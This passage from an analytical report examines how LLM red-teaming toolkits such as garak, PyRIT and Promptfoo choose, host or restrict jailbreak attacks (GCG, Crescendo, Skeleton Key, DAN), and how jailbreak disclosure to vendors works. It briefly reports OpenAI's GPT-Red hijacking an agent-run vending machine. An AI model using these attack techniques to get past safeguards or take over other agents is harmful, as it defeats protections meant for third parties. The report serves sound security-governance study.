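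The main rule for attacks in PyRIT is that they "should always favor being generic". Even if a paper's attack follows one specific path, the PyRIT version should work with any of the toolkit's converters and scorers, and with images or audio where possible. A contributor adapting Lantern, for example, would have to let users add translation or encoding at each step.

A generic attack is more useful to both testers and attackers, because either may need to target a product that the researchers never looked at. *PyRIT* (2024) states that its design "lowers the barrier to entry for conducting adversarial ML attacks", and it is intended to help security researchers test their own models.

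According to Microsoft's *Contributing*, only a member of the company's AI Red Team can merge a pull request. That person checks that the contributor has added tests and updated the documentation. Contributors must also accept a licence agreement declaring that they have the right to give Microsoft the code. If a contributor stops replying, the team may give the work to someone else after two weeks. The only reasons the document gives for a contribution stalling are that the contributor has stopped replying or that the change is no longer relevant.

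PyRIT has separate rules for data. Microsoft's *Contributing Datasets to PyRIT* invites jailbreak templates, sets of harmful requests, and instructions for the models that conduct attacks, and states that PyRIT "doesn't dictate what you should test". Contributors may add the material to PyRIT as a text file if its licence allows this and many users would find it useful. The developers prefer a remote loader, a short program that downloads the data from its original source, if the dataset is large, changes often, or has a licence that requires attribution or limits redistribution.

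Dataset owners keep more control over their data when PyRIT uses a remote loader than when it bundles a copy. Everyone who installs PyRIT gets a permanent copy of a bundled dataset. With a remote loader, the owners can correct the dataset, put it behind a registration form or delete it, and new users will get only what the owners still offer. This control is incomplete because loaders can keep local copies.

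Microsoft's developers choose whether to put a dataset in the download or use a remote loader based on copyright and convenience. A collection of mild insults with a restrictive licence therefore gets a remote loader, while detailed weapons requests with a permissive licence can go into the download. Developers worried about misuse could instead require remote loaders for their most dangerous data.

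Bundling attacks in a toolkit can keep them available after their original source disappears. PyRIT still includes jailbreak templates collected by a website that was offline by October 2024. The site's owner, Alex Albert, had given Microsoft permission to include them. PyRIT's developers evidently took care over permission, but they don't discuss whether it mattered that the templates remained available in the toolkit after the original source went offline.

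### Promptfoo and the smaller projects

Promptfoo has demanding written criteria for one kind of contribution, the connector to a company's language models. The company must have a legal right to offer the models and an identifiable operator. It must also show some sign that it will last, such as funding or paying customers, and explain what it does with users' data. Promptfoo may still turn down a company that meets every condition, because a named connector "signals a baseline of trust to users".

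Promptfoo's guide for contributors has no criteria for including attacks. It lists the contributions the developers particularly welcome, including bug fixes, documentation and connector updates, but not attacks. The developers may expect to write most attacks themselves and so have less need for public rules. Contributors still have to supply tests and show reviewers how to confirm that a change works. Unlike Metasploit's maintainers, Promptfoo's developers do not require contributors to disclose the use of AI tools.

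Promptfoo's *redteam-plugin-development*, a set of instructions for adding plugins, requires each new plugin to have a severity label, a description, a risk category and a grader to judge the target's answers. The severity label is listed with the settings for display names and descriptions, so it is probably meant to show testers how seriously to take a failure. A developer could label a plugin as critical without anyone having to consider whether it should be public.

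Microsoft has another open-source toolkit, RAMPART, for testing AI agents. The checklist for new attacks in *Extending RAMPART* covers code, tests, documentation and automated checks. Some of RAMPART's tests plant hostile text in places where an agent may read it, such as a OneDrive folder or a Slack channel. Contributors must ensure that this text is removed after the test, even if the test crashes. This protects the organisation running the test, much as Metasploit's "defanged" mode protects a client's server, but it does not stop deliberate misuse.

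AVISE, a smaller framework for AI security tests, has a modest version of garak's novelty rule. Under AVISE's *Contributing a Security Evaluation Test*, contributors first check whether a new configuration of an existing test would be enough. If not, they can submit their own test if it passes the automated checks and could be useful to others.

Inspect Evals collects tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, and has more benchmarks than attacks. According to its *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers prioritize evaluations that are well established in the research community. This is stricter than garak's rule, because an attack that was just published could satisfy garak's rule but could hardly be well established. Under Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, reviewers search for code adapted from elsewhere and check that the project credits it.

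On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped taking new evaluation code. Its *About the Register* describes a system in which contributors keep the code in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals ties each entry to one version of that code, which users download and run themselves. The maintainers compare the register to those of other software projects that faced similar problems. If an attack toolkit adopted the same system, its maintainers would decide which attacks to list, but authors would control whether their attacks stayed available. An author who regretted publishing an attack could take it down, though people who had already copied it would still have it.

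*Augustus* describes its scanner as a reimplementation inspired by garak, and its developers run tests to compare their versions with the Python originals. To that extent, garak's maintainers also decide what goes into Augustus. It tells users never to test systems without permission. The introduction gives four steps for adding a probe: create a file, implement the standard interface, register the probe and rebuild the program.

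Praetorian, the company behind Augustus, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* under which an engineer who finds an unknown flaw works with a company committee to notify the affected vendor. The policy covers Praetorian's own discoveries, but most of the attacks in Augustus came from other people's research.

### The ethics statement in the garak paper

The fullest discussion of misuse in any of these projects is two paragraphs by Derczynski and colleagues. They want users to have authorisation because garak, like Metasploit, can affect systems that are in use. They also advise care when reading the results, since many probes are designed to elicit toxic text.

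Garak's developers defend releasing it, though they concede that it may "initially" help malicious users. They expect the weaknesses it helps people report to produce a net gain in safety. They also point out that releasing exploits in conventional security has motivated research into mitigations, which language models lack.

The argument depends on people reporting what they find. garak lets users send their findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit. But reporting is optional, and adding a flaw to a public archive is different from telling the company that can fix it. A user who finds a working jailbreak and doesn't report it gets the full benefit of the tool without contributing to the improvement meant to justify it.

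The two citations give the argument limited support. For the claim about reporting, Derczynski and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Ahmed, Deokar and Lee in the journal *Decision Support Systems*, which reviews ways of disclosing vulnerabilities, with and without a market for them. For the claim about mitigations, they cite "Katie Moussouris: Vulnerability Disclosure and Security Workforce Development", a 2023 piece by Blakley and Cranor in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Both works are about disclosure, and evidence that it helps to tell a vendor about a flaw does not show that it also helps to give the public a program that exploits the flaw.

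Microsoft's developers cite the same 2021 article in *PyRIT*, but for the narrower claim that responsible disclosure "can lead to safer and more secure ecosystems". They ask PyRIT's users to report flaws to model developers or platform providers, and state that they do not support malicious use. They do not say whether releasing PyRIT helps defenders more than attackers.

Garak's defence also relies heavily on the word "initially", which suggests that attackers gain a temporary advantage, followed by a lasting improvement as defenders catch up. This may fairly describe a single release, but contributors keep adding attacks, and each new one could give attackers another temporary advantage. Derczynski and colleagues justify publishing the toolkit but don't say how its maintainers should judge each new module.

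### The rules side by side

In the table, "none" means that the project's contributor guides, described above, contain no such test. A dash marks a point that remains open. The table omits the toolkits DeepTeam and Giskard, as well as the benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which test whether models resist harmful requests.

| Project | Scope | Novelty or publication | Quality | Licence | Misuse | Disclosure |
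|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Security; not content safety or bias | New to garak; article or experiments | About 30 varied prompts; tests; documentation | Origin of borrowed material; sign-off | General warning in 2024 file | Required in 2024 file; absent from current guide |
| PyRIT | Open; bundled data should be broadly useful | New or existing research | Generic design; tests; documentation | Contributor agreement; dataset licence | None | None for contributors; users asked to report flaws |
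| Promptfoo | Detailed for model connectors; none for attacks | None for attacks | Tests; steps to verify the change | None for attacks | None | None |
| RAMPART | Tests of AI agents | None | Tests; documentation; clean-up of planted text | Copyright header | None | None |
| AVISE | Useful to other users | Existing tests cannot do the job | All tests pass | – | – | – |
| Inspect Evals | Evaluations for Inspect | Priority to well-established work | – | Credit for adapted code | – | – |
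| Augustus | Attacks on language models | – | Testing and style guidelines | – | Users need authorisation | Company policy for staff discoveries |

The written criteria mostly concern scope, quality and generality. The clearest exception is garak's 2024 file, which mentions harm and makes disclosure a condition for including an attack. But no project in the table has a rule that requires contributors to estimate how much an attack could help a low-skilled attacker, or one that excludes any kind of attack as too dangerous. The warnings about authorisation apply to people running attacks that the maintainers have already published.

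### A settled judgement or an unexamined default

The maintainers may have considered the danger and concluded that published attacks are fair to include. Derczynski and colleagues did consider it before releasing garak. Maintainers could argue that leaving out an attack that is already public would deprive testers of a tool without keeping the attack from anyone willing to read the paper. garak's request for a paper or post about each probe fits this view.

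Maintainers also have practical reasons to leave an attack's danger out of the written rules. A volunteer can count prompts and run tests but has no good way to estimate how much an attack would help someone cause harm. A published list of attacks too dangerous to include would draw attention to them. Contribution guides are written for contributors, so they may omit considerations that reviewers apply themselves. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team, for example, assess harmful behaviour as their job and could reject a dangerous attack without a written rule.

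Alternatively, the maintainers may have borrowed the customs of open-source security software without ever examining this part of them. Several details favour this explanation. garak's maintainers explain at some length that they must choose probes carefully because of review time and running costs. Promptfoo's developers wrote detailed criteria about trust for model connectors, which shows that they can write such criteria when they see a need. Microsoft's developers can keep datasets out of the download, and they do so to deal with licences.

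The argument that the attacks are already published also doesn't fit the rules very well. garak's maintainers accept experiments in place of an article, and Microsoft's developers invite new research, so an attack can appear first in either project. Even for published attacks, the maintainers justify their tools by saying that packaging makes a real difference. They can't consistently claim that it helps a busy security team a great deal but an unskilled attacker hardly at all, unless they can explain why the two cases differ.

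garak's maintainers seem to have made a deliberate decision to publish the toolkit, and the 2024 disclosure rule suggests that they also considered individual attacks. There is much less evidence that they weigh the danger of each new probe. For PyRIT and Promptfoo, the default explains the written rules somewhat better than a deliberate choice does, but reviewers could easily have discussed reasons that never reached the guides. A pull request that the maintainers refused as too dangerous, or merged after discussing the danger, would be stronger evidence than the wording of any guide.

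## Which attacks are shipped openly, restricted or left out in practice?

garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all include GCG, the automated search for strings of characters that weaken a model's refusals. Each project offers it to users in a different way, which makes GCG a good test of what maintainers do when their written rules give them no answer.

### GCG in three toolkits

Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. garak included it within eleven months. In June 2024, Derczynski and colleagues suggested that users run new searches against well-protected models, because those models may detect the ready-made attack strings.

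garak now has two GCG probes. In the code reference, garak's maintainers list the live search as inactive, or off by default. The other probe is active. It contains 13 saved strings, each attached to two requests, one for bomb-making instructions and one for a plan to steal from a charity. That makes 26 prompts, slightly fewer than the thirty the maintainers recommend to contributors.

The saved strings are old, and at least one recent model, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B, passed all 26 tests that used them, according to an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026). An attacker therefore gains little from the probe that runs by default, while the one that could find new strings is off. The maintainers may have switched it off out of caution, or to spare users a long search that needs a lot of computing. They also switched off BEAST, a rival search whose inventors say it takes one minute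 per prompt on a graphics processor. Computing demands are a weaker explanation for that choice, although the minutes add up over many prompts.

Microsoft's developers include the whole GCG suffix search in PyRIT. They put it in a section for techniques that "do not fit into the core PyRIT functionality", according to Microsoft's *Auxiliary Attacks*, and label it experimental because the code may change without notice. Neither decision has anything to do with misuse. The main obstacle for users is hardware. According to Microsoft's *Generating GCG Suffixes Using Azure Machine Learning*, the search needs a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory. Some high-end gaming cards have that much. A small sample search on Llama 2, a model from 2023, takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the resulting suffix may not work. In an example Microsoft ran in December 2025, the target refused a harmful request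 both with and without the suffix.

Promptfoo runs the GCG search on its own servers and returns the finished prompts. Its *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* page warns that only about 2% of the strings affect models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that the attack suits research better than routine testing. If successes are independent, a user who asked for 20 strings would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one that works.

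Promptfoo's hosted version of the attack is easier for an unskilled attacker to use than PyRIT's open one. It requires an email address and a line in a configuration file, while PyRIT's version requires a powerful graphics processor and time. But hosting lets Promptfoo limit how often people use the attack, or withdraw it altogether.

That control has little effect if attackers can easily run GCG elsewhere. Gray Swan, a company whose founders include some of GCG's inventors, released a simple open-source version in July 2024 and announced in *nanoGCG* (2024) that it was making the attack "more accessible than ever". GCG is also less of a threat than it was. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) describes GCG's strings as incoherent text that existing defences easily detect.

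### Attacks from Microsoft and from the internet

Microsoft discovers attacks as well as packaging them. Digital Watch's *Microsoft details threat from new AI jailbreaking method* reports that Microsoft tested a jailbreak called Skeleton Key on several companies' models in April and May 2024 and published it on 26 June. By then Microsoft had told other AI providers and added protection to the models it manages on Azure, its cloud service. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) reports that PyRIT's developers had already added the attack when Microsoft published it. Testers and attackers therefore got the written description and a packaged version of the attack at the same time.

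Microsoft researchers published another jailbreak, Crescendo, in April 2024, and Promptfoo's code included it by 12 September. That day, Promptfoo's developers made a change that let their servers run attack strategies, but Crescendo isn't on their current list of hosted strategies. Users can run it with a model of their choice.

PyRIT also has Crescendo, and Microsoft's *Releases* includes an early bug fix for it. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*, a copy of the release notes, lists a later change titled "Removing harm specific prevention for Crescendo Orchestrator", which the developers classed as a fix. The orchestrator was the code that ran the attack. It's unclear from the title whether they removed a safeguard that blocked certain harmful requests or just some wording that stopped the attack from working on certain topics. Either way, the attack became more general, as PyRIT's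 contribution rules recommend.

Jailbreaks from the internet need little adaptation. "Do Anything Now" prompts began circulating on Reddit in late 2022, and garak had a set of them by June 2024. Microsoft's *Releases* records that PyRIT's developers accepted a contributor's templates based on the prompts of Pliny, a well-known online jailbreaker. Promptfoo has a plugin that also draws on Pliny's collection.

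Most of the dates below are the latest an attack could have been added, because it may have been in the code for months before the source that mentions it was published. A dash marks an unknown date.

| Attack | First published | Toolkit | Included by | Longest possible delay | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | July 2023 | garak | June 2024 | 11 months | Search off by default; 13 saved strings on |
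| GCG | July 2023 | PyRIT | December 2025 | 29 months | Full search, labelled experimental |
| GCG | July 2023 | Promptfoo | – | – | Search on the company's servers |
| Crescendo | April 2024 | Promptfoo | September 2024 | 5 months | Works with the user's own model |
| Crescendo | April 2024 | PyRIT | – | – | Open; "harm specific prevention" later removed |
| Skeleton Key | June 2024 | PyRIT | June 2024 | None | Open |
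| "Do Anything Now" | Late 2022 | garak | June 2024 | About 18 months | Ready-made prompts |
| Pliny's collection | Continually updated | PyRIT, Promptfoo | – | – | Ready-made prompts |

Nothing in this small sample suggests that maintainers wait longer to package more dangerous attacks. The only attack packaged without delay was one that the toolkit's owner had discovered.

### How Promptfoo's hosted attacks work

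A remote-only module appears in an open-source tool but generates its attacks only on the maintainer's servers. Promptfoo's plugin list marks 115 of its 157 plugins as remote-only in the free edition. These include plugins for weapons, hate speech, bias, medical and financial errors, and attacks on coding agents. At least nine strategies are also remote-only, including GCG and GOAT. Sauter, an architect at Promptfoo, describes GOAT as inspired by research at Meta.

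Suppose the engineer at the shop from the earlier example uses Promptfoo to test the customer-service chatbot, without supplying an OpenAI key or login. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* sets out what happens:

1. The engineer describes the chatbot's purpose and chooses plugins. Promptfoo's software sends the description, the plugin settings and the engineer's email address to the company, which uses the address "for usage tracking".
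2. The company's servers write the attack prompts and return them.
3. The engineer's own computer sends the prompts to the chatbot.
4. The software sends each prompt, the chatbot's answer and the grading criteria back to the company, whose servers judge whether the attack worked.

Promptfoo doesn't normally send files or passwords stored on the engineer's computer, but it does send any password or login header the engineer types into its set-up forms. The command that creates poisoned documents for testing always uploads the full documents.

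Engineers can run ordinary generation and grading through their own OpenAI account by supplying a key, or they can choose another company's model. The remote-only plugins still need Promptfoo's servers, so users lose those plugins if they use the setting that turns off remote generation.

Promptfoo's list of servers that a firewall must allow includes a separate one for "Consent tracking for harmful plugins". The company doesn't explain there what the user agrees to, what the record contains or whether anyone checks it. An email address and a recorded agreement could help the company trace a careless user, but a fraudster can give a throwaway address and agree to any terms.

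Organisations that pay for Promptfoo's on-premises enterprise edition can run every plugin, including those that are otherwise remote-only, on their own machines with no outside connection. Promptfoo therefore cannot monitor how these customers use the attacks, although its sales staff have at least dealt with each customer.

### Why Promptfoo hosts them

Promptfoo gives quality as its reason for requiring some plugins to use its service. *Configuring Inference* describes the service as "optimized for high-quality, diverse test cases", and the plugin list attributes the requirement to "specialized attack generation". None of these documents mentions keeping attacks from criminals.

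There is also a technical reason to host the model that writes the attacks. Most commercial models refuse to write requests for dangerous help, so a tester who asked one for them might get only refusals. Promptfoo's *Harmful Content Plugin* describes using an "unaligned model", one without the usual training to refuse. Hosting such a model saves users from having to find and run one. It also means they don't get the model itself, which is a safety benefit whether or not the company intended it.

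But the need for an unaligned model explains only some of the 115 plugins. Promptfoo also hosts a plugin that tests whether a chatbot recommends a competitor and another that checks telephone billing information, though any ordinary model would write those tests. Yet users can generate SQL injection and shell injection attacks, two classic ways of breaking into a system, with their own models. Promptfoo probably didn't divide the plugins by how dangerous they are.

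Promptfoo probably doesn't host attacks to save money, since it pays for the computing when it hosts an attack and the user pays when it doesn't. Earning money is a more plausible motive. The free edition allows 10,000 probes (single requests to the target) a month, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). Promptfoo says the limits are meant to ensure fair access to its servers, but requests count toward them even when a user generates the tests entirely on a local model, which puts no load on those servers. The research firm Sacra describes the free edition as the company's main way of finding paying customers.

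Hosting also protects the company's own inventions. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* announces two new strategies, meta and Hydra, in October and November 2025, and claims that meta is up to 50% more effective than some multi-turn attacks. Both are remote-only, and a rival could copy them within days if their code were public.

The eleven plugins built on public collections need no hosted generation. They include Pliny's jailbreaks and the harmful requests in two research datasets, HarmBench and BeaverTails. Promptfoo therefore restricts its tools for generating new attacks but leaves open the attacks that other people have already written. This could be justified on safety grounds, because a company can't take back what is already public, while a generator can keep producing new prompts after vendors have blocked the old ones. A company protecting its product would make the same choice. Quality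 is the only motive Promptfoo states outright, and the pattern of hosted plugins fits commercial motives better than safety.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo and planned to build the company's tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Kovacs writes in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* that the price was undisclosed and that investors had reportedly valued the company at $86 million in July 2025. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and keep supporting many companies' models.

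The licence promise has held so far. Promptfoo's code was still under the MIT licence in November 2026, and its developers had released a new version on 25 October. The licence covers only the code that users download, so OpenAI could weaken, reprice or shut down the 115 remote-only plugins without changing the licence.

The purchase creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI now owns a tool that companies use to decide whether its models are safer than its competitors' models. OpenAI could leave out an attack that works well on its own models, or delay adding it until they can resist it. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because a report doesn't show which attacks are missing. NVIDIA and Microsoft have a similar conflict with garak and PyRIT, but anyone can inspect the attacks in those toolkits, while outsiders can't inspect the models on Promptfoo's servers.

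On GitHub, Promptfoo names both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic among its users. If a competitor's staff used Promptfoo's hosted grading on an unreleased model, they would be sending the model's answers to a company that OpenAI owns. They can avoid this by grading with another provider's model and not using the remote-only plugins, or by paying for the on-premises edition.

There is no sign yet that OpenAI has used Promptfoo to favour its own models since buying it. Promptfoo's current list has fifteen entries for attacks on coding agents, which were probably added after the sale, since they don't appear in the monthly highlights up to January 2026. These tests could embarrass OpenAI, which sells a coding agent called Codex. All fifteen run only on Promptfoo's servers, but Promptfoo had been moving its attacks there since 2024, so OpenAI can't fairly be blamed for the restriction.

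### Attacks refused, removed or kept back

There is no known case of the maintainers of garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo refusing or removing an attack because criminals might misuse it. This is only weak evidence that they never do so, because maintainers can discourage contributors in private, and contributors may decide not to submit dangerous attacks. Still, a project that regularly rejected attacks for this reason would probably have left some public arguments behind, as Metasploit's developers did.

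Maintainers do change attacks for other reasons. In November 2025, Promptfoo's developers replaced the data behind the VLGuard plugin with an MIT-licensed version. garak's maintainers included only part of a family of attacks that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published in 2024. The researchers combined a prompt template with an automated search and the reuse of results between targets, but garak's version is "template-only". A template is much simpler to package and quicker to run, so the omission may not have been a safety measure, but it keeps the more powerful combination out of the toolkit.

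Microsoft's developers added loaders to PyRIT for datasets of harmful material, including WMDP, a benchmark that tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Anyone who installs PyRIT can request these datasets.

OpenAI has openly withheld an attack tool to prevent misuse, though it did so in its own laboratory, not through Promptfoo. The tool, GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a model trained by rewarding it for successful attacks on other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that it found working prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also took over a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cut the price of expensive goods to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

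OpenAI wrote that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that these abilities stay "out of the hands of adversarial actors". *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) described this more strongly, as a refusal to release a tool that works too well. OpenAI did publish an example of a new kind of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. The attack's success rate was above 95% on GPT-5.1 but had fallen below 10% on OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

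Neither attackers nor Promptfoo's users can run GPT-Red. OpenAI can train its own models against its strongest attack tool, while a bank or a rival laboratory has to use weaker ones. Withholding GPT-Red is good for both safety and OpenAI's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

### What each restriction costs

Maintainers have several options between publishing an attack in full and leaving it out:

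| Restriction | Example | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default | garak's live GCG search | Must learn the probe's name | May never know the test exists |
| Partial version | garak's template-only probe | Must rebuild the missing part from the paper | May underestimate the danger |
| Gated data | A dataset whose owner requires registration | Must register, perhaps under a false name | Must register and wait for approval; automated tests are harder to set up |
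| Delayed release | Skeleton Key, until Microsoft had told other vendors | Must wait, or find the attack independently | Cannot test for the flaw in the meantime |
| Hosted generation | Most of Promptfoo's plugins | Must give an email address and stay within a quota | Must share details of the system; cannot work offline without paying |
| No release | GPT-Red | Must build an equivalent | Must build an equivalent |

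Switching an attack off by default is almost useless as a safeguard, because it mostly hides the attack from people who weren't looking for it. But it makes sense as a default for attacks that are slow, expensive or likely to crash the target.

Gated data and partial versions are better at separating skilled from unskilled attackers. Researchers and competent criminals can both rebuild the missing part of garak's template-only probe from the published paper, but a low-skilled attacker probably can't. Honest testers without specialists also lose out, and they are the group garak's developers most wanted to help.

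Hosted generation lets maintainers withdraw an attack after releasing it, which no form of open release allows. If criminals start using a Promptfoo strategy, the company can block their accounts or disable the strategy that same day for everyone except customers who run it on their own machines. It can't recall prompts it has already generated, because those have to reach the user's computer before the test can begin. An attacker could collect several thousand a month within the free quota and share the ones that work.

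Honest testers have to give up privacy to get this advantage, and some organisations refuse. GenAIScript, a scripting tool from Microsoft, can run Promptfoo's tests, but its developers turned remote generation off by default. A hospital or a bank may have rules against sending its chatbot's answers to an outside company. The fraudster in the earlier example has no such rules to follow and no confidential system to protect.

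## Should a module wait until the vendor has been told, and what do hosts and laws require?

In coordinated disclosure of a conventional software flaw, a researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor acknowledges the report and distributes a fix, and the researcher then publishes. A deadline, such as the 60 days Rapid7 normally allows, stops the vendor from delaying forever. The maintainers of an attack tool can add the exploit when the researcher publishes.

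If the university group behind Lantern, the hypothetical jailbreak, had tried to follow this sequence before publishing, it would have had difficulty with the first step.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Many vendors don't accept jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. 36% of the companies had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those treated them as eligible reports. By comparison, ten of the fourteen policies that mentioned prompt injection treated it as eligible, as did all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data.

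Google's explanation was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a sensible test for ordinary software, where the usual worry is that one user will get into another's account. But it leaves out people who have no account with the vendor, and they are the likely victims if someone extracts weapons instructions from a model.

A jailbreak that earns no reward may still interest the vendor. Piao and colleagues found eight companies, including OpenAI and Cohere, that excluded AI problems from their formal programmes but accepted reports of them by form or email.

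The group would also have to work out who the vendor is, since Lantern works on three commercial models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share the weakness. The group would therefore have to file three reports on different forms. The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields. Companies that build products on somebody else's model may also receive reports about flaws they can't repair. If Lantern also works on an open-weight model, the model's developer can improve the next version but can't update the copies people already have.

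### What counts as a fix

Machine-learning models have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. A patched program, by contrast, normally either has a flaw or doesn't. Fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining what it is for. Users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, and a weakness that disappears in one version can return in the next.

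Some developers even doubt that a fix is possible. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that model security problems are not standalone vulnerabilities "that can be fixed directly". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", so removing the feature is often the wrong answer and the product needs protection against exploitation at scale instead.

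Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A developer can train a filter to catch Lantern's conversations without removing the model's underlying ability to answer the forbidden requests. Lantern would then work less often, and somebody would have to decide how low its success rate must fall before it counts as fixed. OpenAI has set such a threshold for one kind of report, accepting a prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack with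 a much lower success rate could still be useful to a scammer who sends thousands of emails.

### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose to replace "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they define as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Vendors would write these down in an extended model card, the document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. A report would then go through the following steps:

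1. The reporter submits sample inputs, with the outputs that the model should not have produced.
2. The vendor checks whether the samples support the report.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the reporter.

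Software would keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions of the model. A jailbreak would count as fixed if its samples stopped working and didn't start working again. This definition is workable but weak, because an attacker can reword the samples.

The vendor also has a lot of control over what counts as a flaw. One of the proposal's sample scope statements, for a language model with no protections, puts prompt injections out of scope, so Lantern wouldn't count as a flaw under that statement. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would widen the scope to cover popular uses that the vendor did not plan for.

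Later proposals mainly address how to report flaws that affect many vendors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that send reports to subscribers, so Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its Llama models. Longpre and colleagues built a similar tool after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter fills in one form with six required fields, and the software can send it to whichever developers, agencies and databases the reporter selects, so Lantern's discoverers could notify all three vendors in one sitting.

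Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and impose a limited embargo while the developers work on a fix. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish with credit. Their model is CERT/CC, which has done similar work for conventional software since 1988. The end of the embargo would also give toolkit maintainers a date on which to merge the module.

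### What the main developers accept and forbid

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks. Researchers who want a reward for reporting a jailbreak have to apply to a private programme. According to OpenAI's July announcement, the current programme concerns biology and pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that defeats the whole of OpenAI's biosafety test. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

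Anthropic has three reporting channels with different terms. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, for which it lists a separate email address. Under the policy, Anthropic asks researchers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until they receive written confirmation, but promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its private programme for jailbreaks is stricter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule against disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without express consent.

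The third channel accepts jailbreaks that get the model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone may use it without signing an agreement. They may also warn other vendors, and may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had shut down access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak days after its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that when the model returned, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks.

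In 2023, Google accepted reports of prompt injections that altered a victim's account but excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as outside the October 2025 programme, though Google still encourages people to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons inside Google's product and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak's method. SpaceXAI takes reports by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

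| Developer and channel | Who can report a jailbreak | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private biology programme | Accepted applicants | Everything is under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, private programme | Accepted applicants | Needs consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber channel | Anyone, unpaid | Timing agreed with Anthropic |
| Google, feedback in the product | Any user | – |
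| SpaceXAI, email | Anyone | – |
| Meta, disclosure programme | Nobody; jailbreaks are excluded | – |

Under these agreements, a researcher who submits a jailbreak to one of the private programmes can't later contribute it to garak without the developer's permission, even if the jailbreak no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it's unclear whether participants may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The agreements don't bind anyone who finds the jailbreak independently, so it could still end up in a toolkit.

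### Waiting for vendors or merging at once

The case for waiting is strongest when an attack is still secret and the vendor can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that if a powerful jailbreak appears on social media first, criminals can use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They consider an embargo of a few months, once normal in software security, a reasonable compromise between immediate publication and permanent silence.

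Lantern's paper is already public, so its technique is no longer secret. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, was published without advance notice to vendors because the request framings that worked were already widely known. It still omits the exact prompts, on the grounds that they could help attackers without adding much to the research. A maintainer who turns such a paper into a module has to write the missing prompts, or code that generates them.

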